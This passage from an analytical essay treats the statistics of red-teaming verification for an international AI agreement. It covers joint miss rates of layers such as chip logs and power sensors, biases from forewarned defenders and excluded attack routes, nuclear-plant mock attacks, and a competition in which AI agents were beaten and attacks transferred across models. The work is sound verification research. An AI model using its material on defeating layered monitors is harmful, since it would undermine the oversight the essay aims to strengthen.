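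The same model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did. A campaign that only replayed known evasions would have shown this improvement and missed the remaining weakness. The test covered only one AI model, so the sevenfold difference may not apply to chip logs or power sensors, but the bias would probably be in the same direction.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single try to 80% for at least one success in 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. The smaller rise implies that the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, so few of them had a success rate close to the 57% average.

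A later competition shows how the choice of target can affect results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and beat every model at least once. This shows that each model had a weakness, but not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A red team that developed its evasions against a weak prototype would therefore probably underestimate how often the finished layer could miss.

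Some attacks worked across many models, possibly because the models shared weaknesses in how they follow instructions. If one AI agent audits the chip logs and another audits the power readings, such attacks could cause joint misses. A red team should therefore try every method that fools one agent on the other.

If layers are repaired during the campaign, pooling all the attempts can overestimate the repaired stack's joint miss rate. For example, if two layers miss independently, each missing 20% of attempts before a repair halfway through and 5% afterwards, the pooled joint miss rate is 2.1%, but the repaired stack's rate is only 0.25%. Pooling also gives a dependence ratio of about 1.4, even though the layers are independent both before and after the repair. Repairing only one layer would not create this false dependence, because the other layer's miss rate would stay the same.

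If the team improves while the builder repairs the layers, the two changes can cancel out and the miss rate can look stable. To prevent this, the organisers can freeze both layers for a block of trials and allow repairs only between blocks. After a repair, the team should try new evasions as well as the one that prompted it, because repeating the old one only tests whether the builder has fixed it.

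### Defenders who expect the test

Layers that rely on people may perform better when the staff know a test is coming. The NRC's mock attacks on nuclear power plants between 1991 and 2001 give some idea of how much. In each evaluation, a team playing terrorists tried to get past a plant's guards and simulate sabotage. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports of 80 evaluations, for which plants had received up to 12 months' notice. In 45, the plants had strengthened their defences beyond their official security plans or given guards extra training. Ten of those plants (22%) lost at least one exercise, compared with 19 of the 35 plants (54%) that kept to their plans.

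Averaging all 80 evaluations would give a failure rate of 36%, which is probably too low for a plant on a normal day. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the plants that prepared may have been better run anyway. Even the 54% failure rate for the 35 plants may be too low, because some of them were probably stronger than usual too. The reports recorded extra guards in only 11 evaluations, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 had used more guards than the security plan required, by an average of 80%.

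The US Department of Energy, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, also gave up to a year's notice. But it required any improvement made for an exercise to become part of the site's permanent security plan, and inspectors returned to check. A campaign could apply the same rule to any extra inspectors or more sensitive alarms added for the test, so that the stack it tests is the one that stays in use.

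More specific information can distort results further. In June 2003, guards at the Energy Department's Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee won all four scenarios of a test, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The result made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. After the first scenario, other guards had also heard the order of the remaining attacks.

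Several current and former guards also told the inspectors that colleagues had cheated in earlier tests, for example by putting tape or mud over the sensors that registered simulated gunshots. The inspectors found the accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them. Two employees accused of passing on test information denied it.

If warnings cut the miss rate of each of two verification layers from 20% to 5%, and the misses are independent, the joint miss probability falls from 4% to 0.25%. If warnings leak before only some trials, they also create false dependence, because both layers do well on the same trials. Organisers can choose dates at random and keep the scenarios from anyone who operates a layer. They can also record predictions before each trial, which is useful because the manager at Y-12 noticed the problem only by comparing the result with a forecast.

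### Attack routes left out

Organisers may exclude a route because it is dangerous, secret or too expensive to test, or because it works. The official in charge of the NRC's programme told GAO that the mock attackers never used certain capabilities that plants were supposed to withstand. The official said that using them would have made the exercises too rigorous and produced too many defeats, which might have led to the end of the programme.

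Leaving out a route that defeats several layers together is especially misleading. Suppose that on the permitted routes each layer misses 10% of attempts independently, so the joint miss probability is 1%. If 5% of real attempts would use a forbidden route that neither layer can detect, such as training on undeclared consumer devices, each layer's overall miss rate is 14.5%, the joint miss probability is 5.95%, and the dependence ratio is 2.8. Adding more trials on the permitted routes would not reveal the extra violations or the dependence.

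Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, recommends treating red-team results as a snapshot under specific conditions. CSET points out that organisers' predictions about possible harms influence which scenarios and testers they choose, so a harm nobody predicted may go untested. It also notes that most exercises test an AI model in isolation and recommends testing whole systems where possible.

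If a route must stay out of the campaign, the organisers can publish it as an exclusion and calculate how much it could change the estimate. In the example, where the estimate is 1%, the parties might agree that at most 5% of attempts would use the forbidden route. The joint miss probability is then between 0.95%, if the layers catch every such attempt, and 5.95%, if they catch none. This range is less precise than the single estimate, but it includes the true probability.

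### Uneven effort across layers

A red team of hardware specialists may spend months forging chip logs and an afternoon disguising the power draw. It will find a high miss rate for the chip logs and a low one for the power sensors, mostly because of how it spent its time. Suppose each layer independently misses 30% of attempts that receive the team's full effort and 5% of those that receive a token effort. If the team always concentrates on the chip logs, both layers will miss 30% × 5%, or 1.5%, of its attempts. A violator who put full effort into both layers would succeed 9% of the time.

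Uneven effort can also create or hide dependence. In each row of the next table, each layer gets full effort in half the trials, so each misses 17.5% of attempts overall. For any given levels of effort, the two layers' misses are independent.

| How the team divides its effort | Joint miss probability | Dependence ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full effort on A in half the trials, on B in the other half | 1.5% | 0.5 |
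| Each of the four combinations in a quarter of trials | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| Full effort on both layers in half the trials, on neither in the other half | 4.6% | 1.5 |

Organisers could use the middle design, in which the four combinations are full effort on both layers, on A only, on B only and on neither. This removes the false dependence and shows what happens when an attacker puts full effort into both layers. Even if organisers don't control the team's effort, they should record the hours and budget it spent on each layer.

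The attackers' skill and motives matter as well as the amount of effort. GAO found that the mock terrorists in the NRC's exercises included off-duty guards and plant managers with no training in attacking. Some might also have wanted the plant's own guards to win. The Energy Department instead used a team of guards from all its sites, trained in offensive tactics. Attackers who would prefer to fail make every layer look better, so the organisers should look for attackers with no stake in the stack's reputation.

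### Unrealistic bypasses

Assumed-bypass trials produce evidence about q, B's miss probability after a miss by A, much faster than ordinary joint trials. But the bypass can remove the dependence the organisers want to measure. In the campaign with equal numbers of easy and hard attempts, nearly all attempts that get past A are hard, so q is 38%. If the organisers give the team a signing key for a random selection of attempts, half of them will be easy. B will then miss 21% of them, the same as its overall miss rate, and the layers will look independent. Multiplying by A's 21% miss rate gives a joint miss probability of 4.4%, but the true figure is 8.0%.

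The analyst can correct this by weighting each class of attempt by its chance of getting past A. An easy attempt has a 2% chance and a hard one has a 40% chance, so the corrected estimate is

q = (0.02 × 2% + 0.40 × 40%) / (0.02 + 0.40) = 38%

This requires testing A separately on each class and having a good way to tell the classes apart. If A has already missed some attempts in ordinary trials, the team can also use the methods from those attempts in its bypass trials.

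A bypass can also make the stack look worse than it is. A real violator would have to steal the signing key, perhaps with an insider's help, and someone might report the theft. If B is the whistleblower programme and a quarter of thefts would lead to a report, supplying the key to the team makes the estimate of B's miss probability a third too high. The team could try to steal the key in a few trials to see whether B detects it.

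### Who controls the test

Many of these design choices can favour whoever built or operates the layers. At Y-12, the company that supplied the guards also helped to plan the tests, and the Inspector General told managers to consider whether one contractor should do both. In Lucid's testbed, by contrast, the host institute writes the test plan and the builder does not review it.

The same question is currently in dispute in US nuclear security. Under a 2005 law, the NRC has been running mock attacks at each nuclear plant every three years. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the agency decided in April 2026 to have plant owners run their own exercises by 2028, with NRC staff observing. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stricter reactor security, argues that owners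 will be able to tilt the exercises in favour of their guards. Lyman also reports that about 5–10% of plants still fail each year. If that figure falls after 2028, it will be hard to tell whether the guards have improved or the attacks have become easier. Running both kinds of exercise at the same plants for a period would help separate the two explanations.

Using several independent teams reduces the influence of any one team's habits. It also allows a rough estimate of how many weaknesses they have all missed. If one team finds eight shared weaknesses, another finds six and three appear on both lists, the two-list method for estimating population size gives a total of 8 × 6 / 3, or 16. The teams have found 11 between them, so about five would remain. That number is probably too low if the teams have similar training, because they will tend to find the same weaknesses.

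*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes rules for tests of an AI agreement between rival states. The parties would agree on threat models beforehand, disclose who funds the tests, arrange independent replication and report confidence intervals. For work too sensitive to publish, a panel with security clearance or the trust of both sides would protect the methods and release the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, hopes these rules would make it harder for opponents to produce a new technical objection whenever an agreement was close.

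Agreed threat models would help most with excluded routes and the mixture of attempts, because the parties would have to argue about both before they knew which choices favored them. Replication would help with differences in skill and effort, unless the second team had the same blind spots or worked under the same restrictions. Confidence intervals would help less with these biases, because they account only for chance variation. In the example with a forbidden route, a campaign of 1,000 trials would typically produce about ten joint misses. The 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%, well below the true rate of 5.95%, and more trials would only narrow it around the wrong value.

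Daley accepts that the rules would not remove politics from verification and would fail if the parties did not trust the panel. The historical model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision. Each cycle would then contain few trials, and analysts could pool the results only if the organisers recorded every change to the layers, the permitted routes and the scoring rules.

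## Can a model of random failures describe a deliberate adversary?

Engineers who assess the risk of reactor accidents usually leave deliberate attacks out of their models. The American Nuclear Society's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) covers fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds, and the only hazards it explicitly excludes are security threats such as sabotage and terrorism. Wishart and colleagues reproduce the list of causes that analysts use to classify component failures, which has an entry for accidental human action but none for deliberate acts. Applying alpha factors to verification layers therefore means using them for deliberate attacks, which reactor models usually omit.

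### The objection

Two pumps may fail together because the same faulty procedure affected both. Nobody causes such failures deliberately, so a long record of them gives a fair idea of how often they will recur. An adversary instead looks for a weakness that the layers share and reuses it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, expect intruders who find a security hole to exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The rate of joint misses could therefore be near zero one year and near 100% the next, with no change to the layers.

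The rate in a campaign also depends on who is attacking. One team might get past both layers in three of 60 attempts, while another with twice the budget and a former employee of the sensor manufacturer might do so in 30, so neither figure describes the layers alone.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that an estimate can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. In another example, the attacker picks whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed. A published table of miss rates for each kind of evasion could guide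 a violator in the same way.

Attackers can also do research before they act. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) point out in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* that an attacker may be able to buy an encrypted industrial controller and study it in a private laboratory. A state could do the same with AI chips and power sensors. Suppose it has 20 evasion plans, each with a 4.1% chance of getting past both layers, the estimate from the invented 60-trial campaign. If each plan either always works or never does, independently of the others, there is a 57% chance that at least one works. A state that can rehearse all 20 will find a working plan, if there is one, and use only that.

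Better information makes the attacker more dangerous in Brown and Cox's own example, although they think that better-informed attackers may be less dangerous because they call off attacks that would fail. In the example, one plan has a 30% chance of success and the other 60%. An attacker who knows only these odds always tries the second plan and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can find out beforehand whether each plan will work attacks only 72% of the time, but succeeds in every attack.

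### Deliberate acts are still uncertain

Littlewood and Strigini reply that "deliberate" describes how an attack causes a failure, not the sequence of failures that the system's owner sees. Engineers similarly once argued about whether probability applied to software, since a program with a bug fails every time it receives the same input in the same state. It does apply, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which of them will trigger a bug. An inspectorate also doesn't know which evasion a state will try or whether the layers will catch it. Its probabilities express degrees of belief, which it can revise by Bayes' rule.

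This argument is a good defence of using probabilities, but it doesn't justify any particular model. Littlewood and Strigini accept that security may need different models from reliability. The alpha-factor likelihood assumes that failure events are independent draws with fixed alpha factors, and both assumptions fail when an adversary repeats a successful trick.

### Is an attack like a storm?

One group of failures in the reactor data looks more like an attack. From 2006 to 2020, analysts attributed 21 common-cause events to extreme environmental stress, such as surges of debris that can plug strainers. Wishart and colleagues give an α_2 of 0.219 for these failures, more than ten times the generic 0.0205. The conversion formula for pairs turns this into a 36% chance that the second component has failed if the first has, compared with 4% under the generic prior.

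Wishart and colleagues recommend considering whether to remove these failures from the common-cause data. Current models treat the failures as random events that might follow any disturbance at the plant, but they follow directly from the stress. They would model the failures like the effects of a fire or flood, as consequences of an event that the analyst represents explicitly.

In the same way, the layers' misses are consequences of an evasion attempt. If we follow the analogy, we need to estimate separately how likely a state is to attempt a given kind of evasion and how likely the layers are to miss it. A red-team campaign provides evidence only on the second. The earlier conditional model already has this form because its probabilities a, q and r each apply to an attempt. The argument about environmental stress is therefore a reason to prefer that model to alpha factors.

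The analogy fails for the first estimate, the likelihood of an attempt. A state may be more likely to attempt evasion where verification is weak or where it has succeeded before, but the arrival of debris doesn't depend on how weak a plant's strainers are or whether they were blocked last time. Analysts can also count past storms, whereas there is no record of states evading AI agreements. Littlewood and Strigini consider statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. The parties therefore have to base the likelihood of an attempt on political judgement, or leave it out and ask only what would happen if a state tried.

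### Specifying the adversary

One reply to the objection is to make every estimate conditional on a stated class of adversary. Reactor analysts do something similar with earthquakes, which they divide by severity. In an illustration from ANS, shaking at 0.1 g might lead only to a manual shutdown, while shaking above 0.75 g might break pipes and drain coolant from the reactor. A red-team campaign could likewise report one joint miss probability for a small company with commercial tools and another for a state with an intelligence service.

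The NRC already uses this approach for attacks on nuclear plants. It defines a "design-basis threat", the attacker characteristics, equipment and tactics that every plant must be able to defend against, and its mock attackers must match it. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025, the defence was effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Those results apply to the defined threat and are little guide to how the plants would do against a larger or better-equipped force.

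Hypothetical data from Brown and Cox show how misleading it can be to pool different classes:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works better than attack A for both groups of attackers. In the pooled data, A looks about four times as likely to succeed as B because the elite attackers nearly always chose A. A defender who responded by strengthening defenses against A might drive the elite attackers to B, where they would do more damage.

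Separating the classes solves this problem only if the classes describe things organisers can check, such as budget, months of access and inside knowledge. "State-level" is too vague, since two very different teams could both claim it. The label also doesn't determine which evasion a state-level adversary will choose.

### Assuming that the violator chooses well

The joint miss probability depends on the mix of attempts, and Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control that mix. Game-theoretic models account for this by treating the violator's choice as a response to the defences. In the simplest version, the violator knows the miss rate for every evasion and picks the evasion with the highest rate. The numbers in this table are invented.

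| Kind of evasion | Share of campaign | Joint miss probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forged logs and disguised power draw | 60% | 1% |
| Help from staff at the data centre | 30% | 4% |
| Tampering by a supplier of both layers | 10% | 23% |
| Whole campaign | 100% | 4.1% |

Against this violator, the relevant joint miss rate is 23%, not the 4.1% average. This also changes which joint misses the inspectorate should reduce first. If it eliminated joint misses of forged logs, the average would fall to 3.5%, but this violator's chance of success would not change. If it cut the joint miss rate for supplier tampering to 2%, the violator would switch to bribing staff and succeed 4% of the time.

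Real violators may not know the rates, and inspectors may not know what violators know. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst case across all the probabilities the attacker might be acting on. In their example with the 30% and 60% plans, the defender can protect one target heavily or both lightly. If the attacker has no further information, protecting the likelier target heavily saves an expected 540,000 lives, and protecting both lightly saves 480,000. If the attacker can learn in advance whether the likelier attack would work, and switches targets when it wouldn't, protecting both lightly saves 576,000, and protecting the likelier target heavily still saves 540,000.

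A game can also represent deterrence, which has no equivalent for pumps. Suppose a state would lose three times as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 75%, so a 23% chance would deter the state. But if supplier tampering either always works or never does, and the state can rehearse it in private, the state has a 23% chance of discovering a method it can rely on. Deterrence therefore depends on keeping violators uncertain whether an attempt will succeed, as well as on catching them.

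These models require someone to specify the violator's goals, options and knowledge. A worst-case rule requires fewer assumptions, but it covers only the routes that somebody thought of. It can also overstate the risk, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In a campaign of 60 trials, for example, the estimate for supplier tampering would rest on six trials.

### How much effort a joint bypass takes

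Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed replacing time to failure with the effort an attacker needs for a breach. If E is that effort, the security of a system is

R(e) = P(E > e)

the probability that it withstands an attack costing e. Effort can include money, time and skill, and the probability is conditional on a stated environment of threats. Martz and Johnson (1987), in *Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, had already used a similar idea for physical barriers, with probability distributions for the time needed to defeat a fence or a vault door.

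For verification, e could be the number of team-months needed to find a way past all the layers. This deals with part of the objection, because a larger budget becomes a number in the model instead of a hidden influence on the miss rate. It also shows how little a clean campaign can establish about a stronger adversary. Suppose that several teams spend 60 team-months between them without finding a joint bypass. If the chance of finding one is the same in every team-month, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

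ln 20 / 60 = 0.05 per team-month

or one bypass every 20 team-months. At that rate, a violator who also spent 60 team-months would have a 95% chance of finding one. To show with 95% confidence that a violator has less than a 10% chance, the campaign would need about 28 times the violator's own effort. For a violator who can spend 200 team-months, that comes to nearly 5,700.

The constant rate is doubtful. Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which would make success less likely as effort goes on. Attackers also learn about the system, which would make success more likely. The two effects might cancel out, but the group thought only experiments could show whether they do. They also doubted that many small attacks are equivalent to one large one, and suggested that some systems might withstand unlimited effort. *Towards operational measures of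 computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two follow-up experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward.

Some attacks hardly fit the scale. The effort of offering a bribe is money spent all at once. Gashi and colleagues found that using a different encryption key on each channel can greatly increase the work for an attacker who has to search for the keys. But it doesn't fix a serious flaw in the encryption itself, which a corrupt supplier might have planted and told the attacker about. A bypass could take years for a team that didn't know about the flaw, but only an afternoon for a state that did.

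### One joint miss, two readings

Another reply is to treat each joint miss that the red team can reproduce as proof of a flaw, instead of counting joint misses. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one of the three joint misses in the 60-trial campaign came from a maintenance account that a contractor used on both systems. The red team used it to delete entries from the chip log and recalibrate the power sensors. After the campaign, the team did the same in ten more training runs, and both layers missed all ten.

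On the frequency reading, this is one of three joint misses. The estimated joint miss probability is 4.1%, so the parties can accept the stack if the agreement allows 15%.

On the *existence* reading, what matters is that there is a reliable way past both layers. With a flat prior, ten successes in ten repetitions give a posterior mean success rate of 11/12, or 92%, and a 95% probability that the rate is above 76%. The parties should reject the stack until someone closes the account.

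The readings differ in what they assume about the violator. Let f be the probability that a violator knows about the account and uses it. Without that one trial, the conditional model gives a joint miss probability of 3.0% for all other attempts. The overall probability is then

f × 92% + (1 − f) × 3%

| Chance that the violator uses the account (f) | Joint miss probability |
|---:|---:|
| 1.7%, as in the campaign | 4.5% |
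| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 100% | 92% |

Under the frequency reading, f is in effect one in 60, because the red team used the account in one of 60 trials, while under the existence reading it is close to 1. The stack exceeds the 15% limit once f is above about 13.5%, and f could easily be higher than that for a method that a hired team has already found. If the states run the campaign jointly, the potential violator will probably have read the results, so f could well be near 1.

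Treating a joint miss as proof that a flaw exists suits flaws that work every time. If the team had repeated the method ten times and succeeded only once, the original miss might have been due to a tired inspector, and a frequency would describe it better. Organisers therefore need to try to reproduce every joint miss before deciding how to use it.

The NRC uses its mock attacks mainly in the second way. It says their purpose is to find significant deficiencies, which staff review promptly. Where appropriate, the plant adds temporary protection while it works on a permanent fix. A defence with a proven weakness can still have value, though. All the ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to findings in the NRC's lowest category of significance.

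A rule that any flaw disqualifies the stack would also be easy to abuse. Daley recalls that opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed to cavity decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could present every hypothetical evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Evaluators could exclude hypothetical cases by requiring a second team to reproduce the bypass in a complete operation, with resources the stated adversary would have.

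### What the posterior means after a repair

Once the contractor closes the account, the 4.1% estimate describes a stack that no longer exists. Deleting the trial and reporting 3.0% would assume that the repair works, that it creates no new weakness, and that the discovery revealed nothing about other flaws. Even if replaying the trick confirms that the repair works, the last assumption is usually wrong.

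Littlewood and colleagues compare this situation to reliability growth in software, where analysts predict future failures from those that appear as programmers remove faults. A simple version treats the number of shared flaws as a Poisson variable whose mean is unknown. Suppose the analyst's prior for that mean is an exponential distribution with an average of one flaw, and the campaign has a probability d of finding each flaw. If the team finds k flaws and the builders repair them all perfectly, the probability that at least one other remains is

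1 − [(1 + d) / 2]^(k + 1)

Before the campaign, the analyst puts the chance of at least one flaw at 50%. If the team has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw (d = 50%) and finds nothing, the chance falls to 25%. If the team finds one flaw and the builders repair it, the chance that another remains is 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. If the team finds three and the builders repair them all, the chance is 68%. It rises because each discovery suggests that the designers made more mistakes than the analyst had assumed.

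If a second team, also with an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw, tests the stack after one repair and finds nothing, the chance that a flaw remains falls from 44% to 23%. Data from the first campaign still help estimate how many mistakes the designers tend to make, but they no longer provide a miss rate for the current stack.

### From a hired team to a state

Baker and colleagues want verification to work even against states determined to conceal violations. Even with a larger budget, a hired red team would differ from such a state. The state may control the data centre, its staff and some of its suppliers, and it can spend years on an attack. Gashi and colleagues describe an attacker who records messages from a long-lived industrial system and spends five or ten years working out the keys.

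A red team's successes are therefore better evidence about stronger adversaries than its failures are. If a hired team gets past both layers with ordinary tools, a state could probably do it too, but a state may also succeed where the team fails. In the example with one repaired flaw, a small company able to find 10% of any remaining flaws would have about a 6% chance of finding a usable one, while a state able to find 90% would have a 41% chance. The evidence from the campaign is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about what share of flaws the adversary can find.

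Even a red team's success may not carry over to a state if the team had privileges the state would lack, such as permission to handle the inspectors' equipment. The team also risks nothing if a layer flags the attempt. A state might reject a method that works nine times in ten if the tenth attempt would expose the whole programme, and it has to keep the secret long after the training run ends. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Tests with hired testers reveal little about either factor.

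Organisers can bring the red team closer to a state's capabilities by giving it advantages such as design documents, a cooperative insider or a flaw planted by a supplier. The resulting estimate applies to a violator with those advantages, and intelligence agencies can judge whether a particular state has them. Both the estimate and the agencies' judgement need regular updating, since Daley expects AI to improve evasion. A bypass that took experts six months in one campaign might take an AI-assisted team a week in the next.
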